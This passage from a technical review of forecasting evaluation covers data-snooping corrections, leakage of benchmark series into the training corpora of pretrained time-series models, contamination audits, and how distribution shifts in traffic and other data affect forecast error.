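4. Compute $V^*=\max_k\sqrt n\,(\bar f_k^*-\bar f_k)$, where $\bar f_k^*$ is the average on the artificial record. Subtracting $\bar f_k$ removes each model's apparent advantage, so $V^*$ shows what luck alone can produce.
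5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of $V^*$ values that are at least as large as $V$.

The test takes little compute because the models do not have to be retrained for each artificial record. In the example of 20 equally good models, the winner typically scores 1.87 standard errors better than its true value. Tested alone against a reference with that true value, it would have a p-value of 0.03 and look like a real improvement. Allowing for all 20 models raises the p-value to 0.46. To reach the 5% level, the best of 20 independent models needs a lead of about 2.8 standard errors, and the best of 100 needs 3.3.

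In White's procedure, a model with very erratic errors can dominate the maximum, and adding very poor models makes it harder for a good one to pass. Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability (2005) corrects both weaknesses by changing the steps as follows.

1. Divide each model's average advantage by its own standard error before taking the maximum, so that erratic models count for less.
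2. When building the artificial records, treat a model as equal to the reference only if its measured performance leaves that plausible. A model that trails by more than $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ standard errors, about 1.9 for 500 periods, keeps its poor average and so hardly ever produces the maximum.
3. Calculate the p-value as before.

If a researcher adds 80 very poor models to 20 serious ones, the significance threshold in White's test can rise from 2.8 standard errors to 3.3, while the threshold in Hansen's test stays close to 2.8.

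Both tests need the results of every model tried, including the failures and, as White points out, other people's attempts on the same data. Sullivan, Timmermann and White, in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, could come close to this for stock trading rules. They expanded the 26 rules of an earlier study into a much larger collection and applied it to 100 years of daily Dow Jones prices. Nobody can list every neural network that researchers have tried on ETT. The block method also needs many separate blocks, and a test set with three independent 720-step windows has too few.

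Current practice is improving modestly. *Chronos-2* (2025), which introduces Amazon's pretrained forecaster of that name, reports 95% confidence intervals for its scores and raises its p-values to account for the number of baselines. On one benchmark, the model's win rate was 79.5%, with an interval from 70.4% to 87.7%, compared with 72.3% for TimesFM-2.5. The correction accounts for the comparisons in the published table but can't account for model versions that the developers tried and discarded.

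### Wrong rankings and errors after a shift

Selection luck distorts rankings much more than the size of the error. In the 20-model example, the winner's MSE would rise from 0.393 to 0.400 on new data from the same conditions. That increase is small compared with how the electricity models' errors multiplied during the lockdowns, but it is enough to reorder models that differ by 0.001. Untuned baselines and mismatched inputs also mainly affect the ranking, since they make rivals look worse without making the new model's own score wrong. A dropped batch can distort both the ranking and the new model's score.

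When a test period contains only one regime, repeated selection favours designs that suit that regime, and fresh data from the same conditions would confirm the choice. For example, tuning the lookback window on stable hourly data often leads to a long window. After a sudden change of level, a 96-hour window contains only new data after four days, whereas a 720-hour window mixes old and new data for a month. A short-window model that ranks lower on the benchmark may therefore forecast better in the weeks after a break. White's reality check can't detect this because its proof assumes that the series is stationary, so a significant result applies only to conditions like those of the test. Finding the better model for a break requires a separate test on unstable periods.

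## Benchmark data in the training sets of pretrained models

Every safeguard described so far depends on the researcher knowing what data the model was trained on. Someone who trains DLinear on ETT decides where the training data end. But developers of pretrained forecasters collect thousands of public series, often the same ones that benchmarks use, and a researcher who downloads the model usually can't check them all. A supposedly zero-shot forecast may therefore come from a model that was trained on the test data.

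### Direct and indirect leakage

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of leakage. In direct leakage, the pretraining corpus contains the test series itself. In indirect leakage, it contains a different series that covers the same dates and responds to the same events. For example, a model trained on Germany's DAX index through 2020 has that spring's stock market crash in its training data. It can then reproduce the S&P 500's fall over the same weeks without being able to predict crashes.

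Indirect leakage can help more when the leaked series is more closely correlated with the test series. If a model has memorised a series whose correlation with the test series is $\rho$, the best linear forecast from it has a squared error of $1-\rho^2$ times the test series' variance. Compared with forecasting the mean, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce squared error by 81%, and a correlation of 0.63 would reduce it by 40%. These figures assume that the model has memorised the whole series, and real models memorise far less.

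Direct leakage also varies in severity. Shchur and colleagues point out that a model may have trained on the test period, and so already seen the values it is tested on, or only on earlier values of the same series. Earlier values don't reveal the test values, and models trained for a single task use them legitimately, but a forecast from a model that has trained on them is not zero-shot.

### How widely the datasets overlap

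Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets used for 22 pretrained forecasters published up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they found, only about 24 (6%) had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. There was no dataset that every team reserved for testing. For instance, Lag-Llama's developers trained it on parts of the ETT data, which other teams use as a zero-shot test.

Dataset names are an unreliable way to check for overlap. The electricity dataset from the previous sections is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in the *Informer* collection. "Elecdemand" is Australian Electricity Demand divided by 1,000. Two collections have 2015 ride-share datasets that cite the same source, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips. Researchers therefore have to compare the values and allow for differences in scale, sampling interval and missing data.

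In *fev-bench*, a model trained on the hourly version of a series may still count as zero-shot on the daily version, but Meyer and colleagues argue that the two versions should count as dependent. Their case is strong when the dates overlap, because the 24 hourly values add up to the daily total.

### Cases of leaked benchmarks

Meyer and colleagues found direct leakage in several published comparisons. *FoundTS* (2024), a benchmark of pretrained models, included three datasets on which some of the tested models had trained. Meyer and colleagues state that the leak gave those models an MSE "47% - 184%" lower than that of the best models without it, but an MSE can't be more than 100% lower. If they meant that the other models' errors were 47% to 184% higher, the errors of the models with the leak were about 32% to 65% lower. That would fit their statement elsewhere that leakage improved scores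 by over 50%. On the datasets without a leak, the best pretrained model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

In another comparison, on Spanish electricity data, Chronos had a symmetric percentage error of 4.85, against 8.10 for the best model that was not pretrained. The pretrained models' training sets included the Spanish data. These cases show that reviewers can miss leaks, but they are weak evidence of how much leaks improve scores, because the models also differed in design and training data.

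### Retraining a model without the leak

A cleaner comparison is to train the same model with and without the leaked data. In *GIFT-Eval* (2024), Aksu, Woo and colleagues trained new versions of Moirai, a pretrained Transformer, on a corpus that excluded their benchmark's data, and compared them with the original Moirai, whose corpus overlapped with the benchmark. The table gives the largest version's error on three of the affected datasets as a fraction of the true value, first for the original model and then for the clean one.

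| Dataset | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic, 5 minutes | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.81 |
| M_DENSE traffic, hourly | 0.53 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 1.18 | 0.49 / 1.69 |
| Shenzhen taxis, 15 minutes | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 2.14 / 2.24 |

Meyer and colleagues averaged these and similar results and found that the original model's error was lower by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long ones. The advantage grew with model size, from 4 points for the smallest version to 34 for the largest, which suggests that larger models memorise more.

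Their table appears to contain a copying error, since 12 of the 18 values for M_DENSE are identical to values for hourly Seattle traffic. Removing either copy only reduces the large model's average advantage from 34 points to 32. More seriously, the clean large model's long-horizon error on M_DENSE was 1.69, compared with 0.91 for the clean small model, so part of the gap probably comes from an unsuccessful training run or a less suitable corpus. All three model sizes did better without the leak on the Shenzhen data at the medium horizon.

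The leaked data also seem to have been mostly earlier values of the benchmark series. Part of the original model's advantage would then come from ordinary learning about those series, which makes comparing it with zero-shot models unfair but doesn't mean it had memorised the test values.

### Rain gauges inside and outside a training set

*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) measures the effect of contamination in released models without retraining them. This required test series that a model had definitely trained on and similar series that it had not. Data recorded after the model's release could not serve as the unseen series, because rainfall from June 2024 onward was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014. That gap was about twice as large as the effect being measured.

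Yang and colleagues instead used daily rainfall from American gauges. The Chronos corpus includes one subset of a national network but not the neighbouring co-operative stations. The researchers took 299 windows from gauges in the corpus and 300 from gauges outside it, all from 2010 to 2014, with 512 days of input and a 64-day horizon. They matched the 299 windows to the released training files day by day. The typical outside gauge was 39 km from the nearest one in the corpus, so both groups recorded much of the same weather.

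The usual error measures were almost useless here because about 73% of days were dry. The median forecast was therefore nearly always zero, and a small Chronos model had the same MASE as a forecast of no rain. Yang and colleagues instead used cross-entropy, the loss that Chronos minimises in training. Chronos converts values into discrete tokens, and cross-entropy is lower when the model gives the true tokens a higher probability. It is measured in nats, units based on the natural logarithm.

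For the 46-million-parameter Chronos, they estimated the upper limit as follows.

1. The mean cross-entropy was 139.7 nats for gauges in the corpus and 134.7 for gauges outside it. The model did about 5 nats worse on the data it had trained on.
2. Resampling the stations gave a 95% interval for this difference from −5.65 to 16.05 nats. Only the negative end is consistent with a benefit from leakage. Dividing 5.65 by 134.65 gives an upper limit of 4.2%.
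3. The gauges in the corpus were also harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to training. To adjust for this, Yang and colleagues measured how much rain fell in the horizon relative to the usual day-to-day change, and included this in a regression. The difference shrank to 3.15 nats, with an interval from −6.46 to 12.89, so the limit rose to 4.8%.
4. Neighbouring gauges record the same storms, so they repeated the resampling with whole blocks of two degrees of latitude by two of longitude. The limit became 5.2% for this model and ranged from 5.2% to 5.7% across four sizes of Chronos.

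As a check, they ran five models from three other families whose published training sources do not include these gauges. Those models also did worse on the Chronos gauges, by similar amounts. Comparing Chronos with them directly, without the regression, gave an upper limit of 5.8%.

This is good evidence that leakage gave Chronos no large advantage on these gauges, but a smaller one remains possible. The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was 11.5% or more. A limit of 5% is also larger than the margins between many leading models. Since both groups of gauges shared the same weather, the comparison does not measure any benefit from indirect leakage or general familiarity with American rainfall.

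### How often a model must see a series

Yang and colleagues also planted rainfall windows in a small training corpus and continued training six released models on it. Each model made ten passes through the corpus, so it saw a window planted twice 20 times. Some planted windows were exact copies of test windows, some were near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and others were blends with another series. A dose counted as detectable if forecasts improved clearly more on the planted windows than on 400 windows that were never in the corpus.

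The table shows how many exposures detection took. When Yang and colleagues scored two of the models after every pass, they detected exact copies slightly earlier (figures in brackets).

| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | None | None |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20 (8) | None | None |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 10 (9) | 40 | 20 |
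| TimesFM 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | None up to 320 | None | None |

Chronos's original training probably included much less of each rain window. Yang and colleagues estimate that a given day appeared in about 1.2 unmixed training samples, and that the chance that the training included an exact 576-day window was about one in 551. The planted windows also made up 19% of the small corpus and came last in training, which should have made them easier to memorise.

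Small datasets may be at greater risk because, by Yang and colleagues' account, Chronos sampled each of its 28 training datasets equally often, whatever its size. The rain archive has about 235 million values. Chronos also trained on hourly electricity data, according to the training records that Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) compiled for *TSFMAudit*. If that dataset is the size of the Electricity benchmark, which has 8.4 million values, each hour would have appeared in about 33 unmixed samples, compared with 1.2 for the rain archive. Those samples would overlap only partly, so they can't be compared directly with planted copies. Still, the upper limit measured on rain gauges may be too low for the small datasets that benchmarks usually contain.

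### Removing flagged tasks from a benchmark

*fev-bench* requires developers to report every task whose data their model trained on. Shchur and colleagues replace the model's score on those tasks with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no reported overlap. TimesFM-2.5 had overlap on 10% of tasks and Moirai-2.0 on 28%.

When Shchur and colleagues dropped the ten tasks flagged for at least one model other than Moirai-2.0, the ranking stayed the same. They left Moirai-2.0 out of this check because dropping its flagged tasks too would have removed much of the benchmark. The result gives some support for the replacement rule but little information about how much leakage helps, because neither ranking included the leaked scores. Chronos-Bolt's scores had already replaced them in the ranking on the full benchmark.

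A similar caution applies to *TimesX*, the benchmark in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026). Moirai-2.0's MASE was 0.691 on data from before June 2024 and 0.696 on later data. Its published training sources rule out leakage in both periods, so the stable score shows that the two periods were about equally hard for the model.

### Experiments on indirect leakage

Indirect leakage can have a large effect when the training data closely match the test data. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) in which a model forecast Madrid metro ridership without training on any metro data. Its MAE was 248 when the bus, road and train series in its training set ran through the test period and 439 when they stopped before it, so the overlap cut the error by 43%. Almost every training series was closely related to the target, which is rare in a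 large corpus.

Meyer and colleagues tested a case in which the overlapping data made up a smaller share of the training set. They trained a small Transformer on 477 series of cash withdrawals and tourism figures plus seven stock indices, then had it forecast the S&P 500 during 2020. One version was trained on the indices only up to December 2019, and the other on the indices through 2020, which overlapped the test period. Until 1 May 2020, the mean absolute error averaged 190 points with the overlap, about 12% lower than the 217 points without it. The version with the overlap had the lower error in eight of ten training runs. For the rest of the year, the errors were almost identical.

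The runs differed only in their random seeds, so they all cover the same crash. Meyer and colleagues also tuned the two versions separately, which may explain part of the difference. They argue that large pretrained models are probably more vulnerable, because these models can memorise more and their corpora are more likely to include related series. But each series also makes up a much smaller share of such a corpus. The near-duplicates that Yang and colleagues planted affected TimesFM but not Chronos, so the size of the risk probably depends on the model.

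### A test set from 2026

Direct leakage is impossible if the test data did not exist when the model was trained. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compares 13 forecasters on data from 1 January 2026 onward, using seven groups of series from five domains. The table shows the lowest average MASE for each type of forecaster: the six pretrained models, the three models trained on each dataset and the four classical methods.

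| Group | Pretrained | Trained on the dataset | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | **0.689** | 0.870 | 0.928 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | **1.073** | 1.202 | 1.499 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | **0.620** | 0.786 | 0.746 |
| Weather, hourly | **1.043** | 1.093 | 1.191 |
| Air quality, hourly | **0.895** | 0.903 | 1.024 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.155 | 1.227 | **1.045** |
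| Exchange rates, daily | 2.390 | 2.539 | 2.405 |

Pretrained models won five of the seven groups. On electricity, the classical Theta method ranked first, although several pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method was detectably better than a seasonal naive forecast. The exchange-rate test is weak because it covers 29 currencies, all quoted against the euro, over a single two-week horizon.

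The pretrained models' prediction intervals were less reliable than their point forecasts. Averaged over the groups, every pretrained model's 80% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes, and Moirai-2.0's contained about 71%. The intervals of Theta and the other automatic classical methods were too wide.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that every model they tested was published before 2026, but Jain and Sen (2026) announced TimesFM 3.0 in *TimesFM-3* on 31 August 2026, eight months into the test period. The model probably still wasn't trained on test data. According to its model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, its Wikipedia data stop in November 2023 and its Google Trends data at the end of 2022. Its other listed sources are an older public corpus and synthetic data. But we have to rely on this documentation, because the model's release date can't rule out contamination.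 The five wins don't depend on TimesFM 3.0, since in each of those groups an earlier pretrained model also had a lower average MASE than every classical or dataset-trained method.

Meyer and colleagues propose starting the test period after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. If Moghadasi and Ghaderi had done this using release dates, they would have had only a few weeks of data, too little for the monthly group. Continuously updated leaderboards avoid rebuilding the test for each new model.

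### Familiarity with a domain

The pretrained models' lead was largest on Wikipedia page views, where the best of them had a MASE 28% lower than that of the best classical method on weekly data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first checked whether the series' seasonal strength or irregularity could explain the lead, but neither matched its size.

They suggest that the explanation is the models' training data. Wikipedia page views make up most of the TimesFM corpus, so the model may have learned how such series usually behave, including how interest jumps after a news event and then fades. Testing on later dates prevents the model from recalling particular values, but it can still use what it learned about these patterns.

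To check this, they ranked the six pretrained models on every series, so that all the models faced the same difficulty. On 1,500 Wikipedia series, the TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models. On the 754 other series, their lead was only 0.09 places. The difference is statistically clear but modest. TimesFM's relative advantage is larger on a randomly chosen Wikipedia series than on a randomly chosen other series about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the domain made no difference.

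Familiarity with Wikipedia therefore probably explains only part of the pretrained models' lead. On weekly page views, Chronos-2 had a MASE 26% lower than that of the best classical method, compared with 28% lower for TimesFM 3.0. Either pretraining helps on this kind of series in general, or the Chronos models have also learned from page views. The weather results fit the familiarity explanation loosely. Chronos-2 ranked first on the weather group, which comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that was also in the original Chronos corpus, but five other models were statistically tied with it.

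Pretraining is meant to teach a model how a type of series usually behaves, and someone who forecasts page views will still benefit from that. But the score misleads readers who expect the same advantage in a domain missing from the corpus. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend holding out whole domains as well as later dates, which is only possible if developers disclose what their corpora contain.

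### Auditing a model for leaked data

When developers do not disclose their training data, auditors try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given dataset. *TSFMAudit* measures how quickly the model adapts to the dataset. Low error alone is not enough evidence, because a model can easily forecast a smooth seasonal series it has never seen.

1. Fine-tune the model on the dataset for ten passes. After each pass $t$, record the loss $\ell_t$ and the distance $w_t$ that the model's weights have moved.
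2. Calculate the relative fall in loss, $d_t=(\ell_0-\ell_t)/\ell_0$, and the efficiency $a_t=d_t/w_t$. A model that has already learned the data should improve a lot while its weights move little.
3. Repeat this with four reference forecasters that have had no pretraining on time series, to allow for how easy the dataset is.
4. Feed the differences and ratios between the model and the references into a logistic regression, which gives a score for the risk of leakage.
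5. Flag the dataset only if its score is higher than that of every dataset presumed clean in a calibration set.

If the loss falls by 20% while the weights move two units, the efficiency is 0.10. A reference that needs five units for the same fall has an efficiency of 0.04. The ratio of the two efficiencies, 2.5, would count as evidence of leakage.

Li and colleagues tried the audit on six pretrained models and 137 datasets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of leaked and clean datasets it classified correctly, was 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. An audit that caught 25% of the leaked datasets and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones would also score 0.60. The simpler methods they tried scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

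Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows for certain which datasets leaked. Li and colleagues labelled a dataset as leaked only if the developers had documented training the model on it, so some datasets labelled clean may have leaked. This matters under the strict flagging rule, because one undocumented leak with a high score raises the threshold for all the other datasets. For the first Moirai model, only five of the 137 datasets were labelled clean.

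They also ran the audit on the 50 fresh datasets of TIME, which they assumed were not in the training data of any of the six models. The audit cleared 97% of the 300 combinations of model and dataset. This shows that it produces few false positives, but not that it detects contamination, since an audit that never flags anything would have cleared all 300.

Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that audits work only when a model has memorised a lot. They tested four scores based on the model's loss, and none separated the rain gauges in the Chronos corpus from those outside it. Neither did the distance the weights moved, one of the signals in *TSFMAudit*. After 320 exposures to planted copies, all four scores separated those copies from unseen windows almost perfectly, and the weights moved less than half as far for the copies as for unseen data. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence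 that a dataset was absent from training, especially if the model saw it only once or twice.

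## Which kinds of change raise forecast error

Distribution shift causes the part of the gap that leaks and selection do not explain, and the size of that part depends heavily on what has changed. Many current forecasters can adjust to a change in level of any size, but a small change in the timing of a pattern can multiply their errors.

### Why a change of level can be harmless

Let $x$ be the values in the lookback window, $m$ their mean and $s$ their standard deviation. With instance normalization, the network $g$ receives the standardised window, and the forecaster then converts the network's output back to the original units:

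$$f(x)=s\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)+m.$$

Now multiply every value in the window by a positive number $a$ and add $b$. The new mean is $am+b$ and the new standard deviation is $as$, so the standardised window is

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(am+b)}{as}=\frac{x-m}{s}.$$

The network receives exactly the same input as before and returns the same output. Therefore

$$f(ax+b)=as\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)+am+b=a\,f(x)+b.$$

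This property, affine equivariance, holds whatever the network has learned. If the outcome $y$ also changes to $ay+b$, the error becomes $a(f(x)-y)$. For a pure change of level, $a=1$, so the error stays the same however large $b$ is. A change of scale multiplies both the absolute error and the naive forecast's past error by $a$, so the MASE stays the same.

Suppose a hospital's admissions alternate between quiet and busy days, and the network has learned to continue the alternation. The table shows its forecast for the next two days under several changes. The last column gives a common measure of shift severity, the Wasserstein-1 distance between that row's outcomes and the first row's. For two lists of equal length, this distance is the average gap between values in matching positions after both lists are sorted.

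| Change | Last four days | Forecast | Outcome | MAE | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 30, 20, 30 | 20, 30 | 22, 29 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Level rises by 100 | 120, 130, 120, 130 | 120, 130 | 122, 129 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Scale doubles | 40, 60, 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 44, 58 | 3.0 | 25.5 |
| Pattern flattens after the origin | 20, 30, 20, 30 | 20, 30 | 25, 25 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Busy and quiet days swap after the origin | 20, 30, 20, 30 | 20, 30 | 29, 22 | 8.5 | 0 |

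Forecast error is unchanged in the row with the largest distance. It is largest in the last row, where the distance is zero because the outcomes are the same as in the first row but in a different order.

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether the forecasts of two released pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, scale and shift with their input. Doubling a real input window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to every value changed its error by 0.78%, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM deviated from exact scaling and shifting by less than one part in five million.

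This protection is missing while the lookback window still contains values from before the change. If the hospital's level rises by 100 halfway through the window, its four values are 20, 30, 120 and 130. After standardising, the difference between a quiet and a busy day is 0.2, down from 2 before the change, so the jump almost hides the pattern.

The level can also carry information that standardising discards. Suppose a ward with 30 beds has 14, 16, 18 and 20 patients on successive days. A sensible forecast for the next day is 22. The sequence 24, 26, 28, 30 looks identical after standardising, so a model that forecasts 22 for the first sequence will forecast 32 for the second, which is more patients than the ward has beds. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a signal that reaches a ceiling.

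Berthelier and colleagues also compared instance normalization with ordinary standardization by training PatchTST with each, then testing on later dates and on clients or sensors outside the training set. On electricity data, with a week of input and a one-day horizon, instance normalization reduced the MSE from 23.55 to 0.59. Much of that gain probably came from the new clients, whose consumption can be far above or below that of the training clients. On road traffic, instance normalization raised the error by 12% to 18%. They suggest that the traffic series already differed little between periods and sensors, so normalization removed useful information without correcting much.

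A change in a series' shape can raise forecast error even in noise-free data. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on simple artificial series, forecasts from Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto were biased toward the historical mean and underestimated exponential growth, which is how an epidemic wave often begins. Normalization alone does not explain the failure, because fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential series improved several error measures by more than 50%.

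### Nine shifts in road traffic

Bishi and colleagues then asked whether distance measures can identify the shifts that harm pretrained forecasters. They ran Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without further training, on data from three sets of road sensors. METR-LA (Los Angeles) and PEMS-BAY (the San Francisco Bay Area) record speed every five minutes, and LargeST-SD (San Diego) records the number of vehicles every 15 minutes. Each forecast used 512 past steps to predict the next 12, which cover one hour for speed and three hours for vehicle counts.

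For each dataset, the table gives the change in MAE from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from all other sensor clusters to one geographical cluster. The distances are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and vehicles per 15 minutes for the third, so they are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
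| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 | **+18.7%** | **+20.6%** |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 | **+28.6%** | **+8.4%** |
| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
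| LargeST-SD | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Error held steady or fell in 14 of the 18 cases. The off-peak shifts had the largest distance in every dataset, and both models did better on all of them. The San Diego weekend had the smallest distance in its dataset and the largest rise in error.

These changes in error combine the effect of the shift with how hard each condition is to forecast. Quiet roads are easier to predict, so a lower off-peak error is weak evidence of robustness. The comparison also depends on the unit of error. In San Diego, Chronos-2's off-peak error fell by a third when measured in vehicles but rose by 63% when measured as a percentage, because there were fewer vehicles to count.

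Bishi and colleagues therefore also measured how much accuracy the models lost relative to a historical average, which forecasts from past readings without a neural network. On this measure, the Los Angeles sensors no longer count as a failure, since the historical average lost even more accuracy there. The San Diego weekend still had the largest loss of the nine shifts. The weekend error was 21.57 vehicles for the historical average, 23.82 for TimesFM and 26.14 for Chronos-2, although Chronos-2 ranked second of six models on weekdays. Resampling whole days gave a 95% interval of 13% to 45% for the rise in Chronos-2's error. TimesFM's interval was −2% to 20%, so its rise could be due to chance.

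Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays but only 2% higher on Sundays. A likely explanation is the length of the lookback window. At 15-minute intervals, 512 steps cover five days and eight hours, so a forecast made at 8 a.m. on Saturday uses data going back only to Monday. The window includes no earlier weekend days, so a model that continues the recent daily pattern will predict another working day. By Sunday morning, the window includes Saturday. The speed datasets have the same gap, but it probably matters less there because their forecasts extend only an hour ahead and speeds on uncongested roads vary little.

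Further experiments fit this explanation. With lookbacks of 48 and 24 hours, Chronos-2's error did not fall below that of the historical average. The natural next test seems to be a window of more than 672 steps, which would include the previous Saturday. Bishi and colleagues also trained the traffic model Graph WaveNet on subsets of equal size. Its weekend error was 15.35 when the subset included weekends and 29.27 when it had only weekdays, so the kind of training data mattered far more than the amount.

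Adapting Chronos-2 to each input window during the test lowered its training loss on weekdays by 13.1% but raised its weekend MAE from 26.14 to 27.80. A simple rule chosen on validation data worked better. It used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends, and it works because the regime is known from the calendar before the forecast. Over the whole test period, the rule's error was 20.46, still above the 18.50 of a Graph WaveNet trained on the full data.

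Another experiment shows that relative errors can be misleading. Adding instance normalization to the weekday-trained Graph WaveNet cut the gap between its weekday and weekend errors from 43% to 26%, but its weekend error rose from 24.67 to 27.85.

### What distance measures leave out

Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20). When error was measured relative to the historical average, the correlation was 0.02. With only nine shifts, that second figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7, so the data do not rule out a moderate link. They do show that distance was a poor warning for the San Diego weekend.

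The equivariance proof explains why a shift with a large distance can be harmless, but not why one with a small distance did harm. If level were the only problem, measuring the distance after standardising each window should have worked, but when Bishi and colleagues tried this, the correlation was −0.56. The Wasserstein-1 distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compare sets of values ignoring their order, as in the last row of the hospital table, so they can't detect a rush hour that moves or disappears if the overall mix of values stays similar.

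An earlier study reached a more favourable conclusion. Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, trained Lag-Llama and PatchTST on one dataset at a time and tested them on 30 datasets. For models trained on traffic or electricity data, the correlation between a test dataset's distance from the training dataset and the model's loss on it was above 0.60.

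Their distance uses more information than the one in the traffic study. They rescaled each dataset to the range from 0 to 1, drew 20,000 windows of 48 steps, and summarised the windows by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the 48 positions vary together. The distance between datasets $X$ and $Y$ is then

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_X+\Sigma_Y-2\sqrt{\Sigma_X\Sigma_Y}\right).$$

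The first term compares the average windows. The second compares how the windows vary, so it can detect a daily cycle that appears in only one of the datasets.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared whole datasets, such as solar power and Wikipedia visits, which differ in almost every respect, while Bishi and colleagues compared conditions within one road network. A measure that can distinguish between such different datasets may still be unable to distinguish between Friday and Saturday traffic on the same network.

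Even across datasets, distance is only loosely linked to loss, since a correlation of 0.60 accounts for 36% of the variation in loss. The 30 datasets include the training dataset and near-duplicates of it, such as several versions of the electricity data, and these easy cases probably strengthen the correlation. For a model trained on Uber trips, the correlation was negative, so loss tended to be lower at larger distances.

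### Errors at the moment of change

Every forecast horizon in the San Diego comparison fell within one traffic condition, so the comparison left out the hours when traffic changes from one state to another. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined those hours in a workshop paper, *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* They tested two Chronos models and Moirai on 30 congestion-prone sensors at a time from METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, with forecasts up to an hour ahead. They classed a target period as free-flowing if every speed was above 55 mph, congested if every speed was below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise.

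In hour-ahead forecasts on PEMS-BAY, the three models had an average error of 3.04 to 3.09 mph overall, but 11.04 to 11.33 mph during transitions. The overall average was low because most periods were free-flowing, with errors of little more than 1 mph, and transitions probably made up less than a fifth of the data. The gap was smaller on METR-LA, where the error was about 6 mph overall and 10 mph in transitions.

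Much of the transition error may be unavoidable. Suppose a road at the edge of congestion has an even chance of staying at 65 mph or dropping to 15. A forecast of 40 mph is wrong by 25 mph either way. A forecast of 65 is right half the time and wrong by 50 the other half, which also averages 25. No single forecast has a lower expected MAE. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a simple lookup of past speeds had about the same transition error as the pretrained models.

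A forecast range can express this uncertainty, but the pretrained models did this poorly. Chronos-Bolt's 90% intervals contained only 54.9% of the outcomes in PEMS-BAY transitions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the intervals being centred between the two likely speeds. Replacing some of the model's sampled forecasts with past speeds from the same sensor raised the share to 71.2%, but made the intervals roughly 50% to 80% wider.

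The low share is weaker evidence of a fault than it looks, because Wang and colleagues defined transitions by the outcomes. Suppose traffic on a road breaks down one time in ten. A 90% interval from 55 to 70 mph can contain the speed nine times in ten, as it should, and still miss every breakdown. A fair evaluation should also group the windows by something known when the forecast is made, such as the hour or the current speed. The outcome-based figures are still useful to traffic controllers who need to know how large the errors are when roads jam.

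### Cloud workloads

A pretrained forecaster can also be used on a kind of series missing from its training data. In *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six pretrained models on 50 series of requests to Huawei's cloud computing service, drawn from four regions. They report that none of the models had been trained on cloud demand. The data have strong daily cycles and sharp spikes.

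The seasonal naive forecast, which repeated the last day, beat all six models in all 12 combinations of region and horizon. The table gives the MASE for forecasts eight hours ahead.

| Forecaster | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | **1.875** | **1.398** | 1.179 | **1.299** |
| Linear model | 1.994 | 1.550 | **1.153** | 1.578 |
| VisionTS | 1.966 | 1.711 | 1.431 | 1.424 |
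| TTM | 2.275 | 2.396 | 1.943 | 2.369 |
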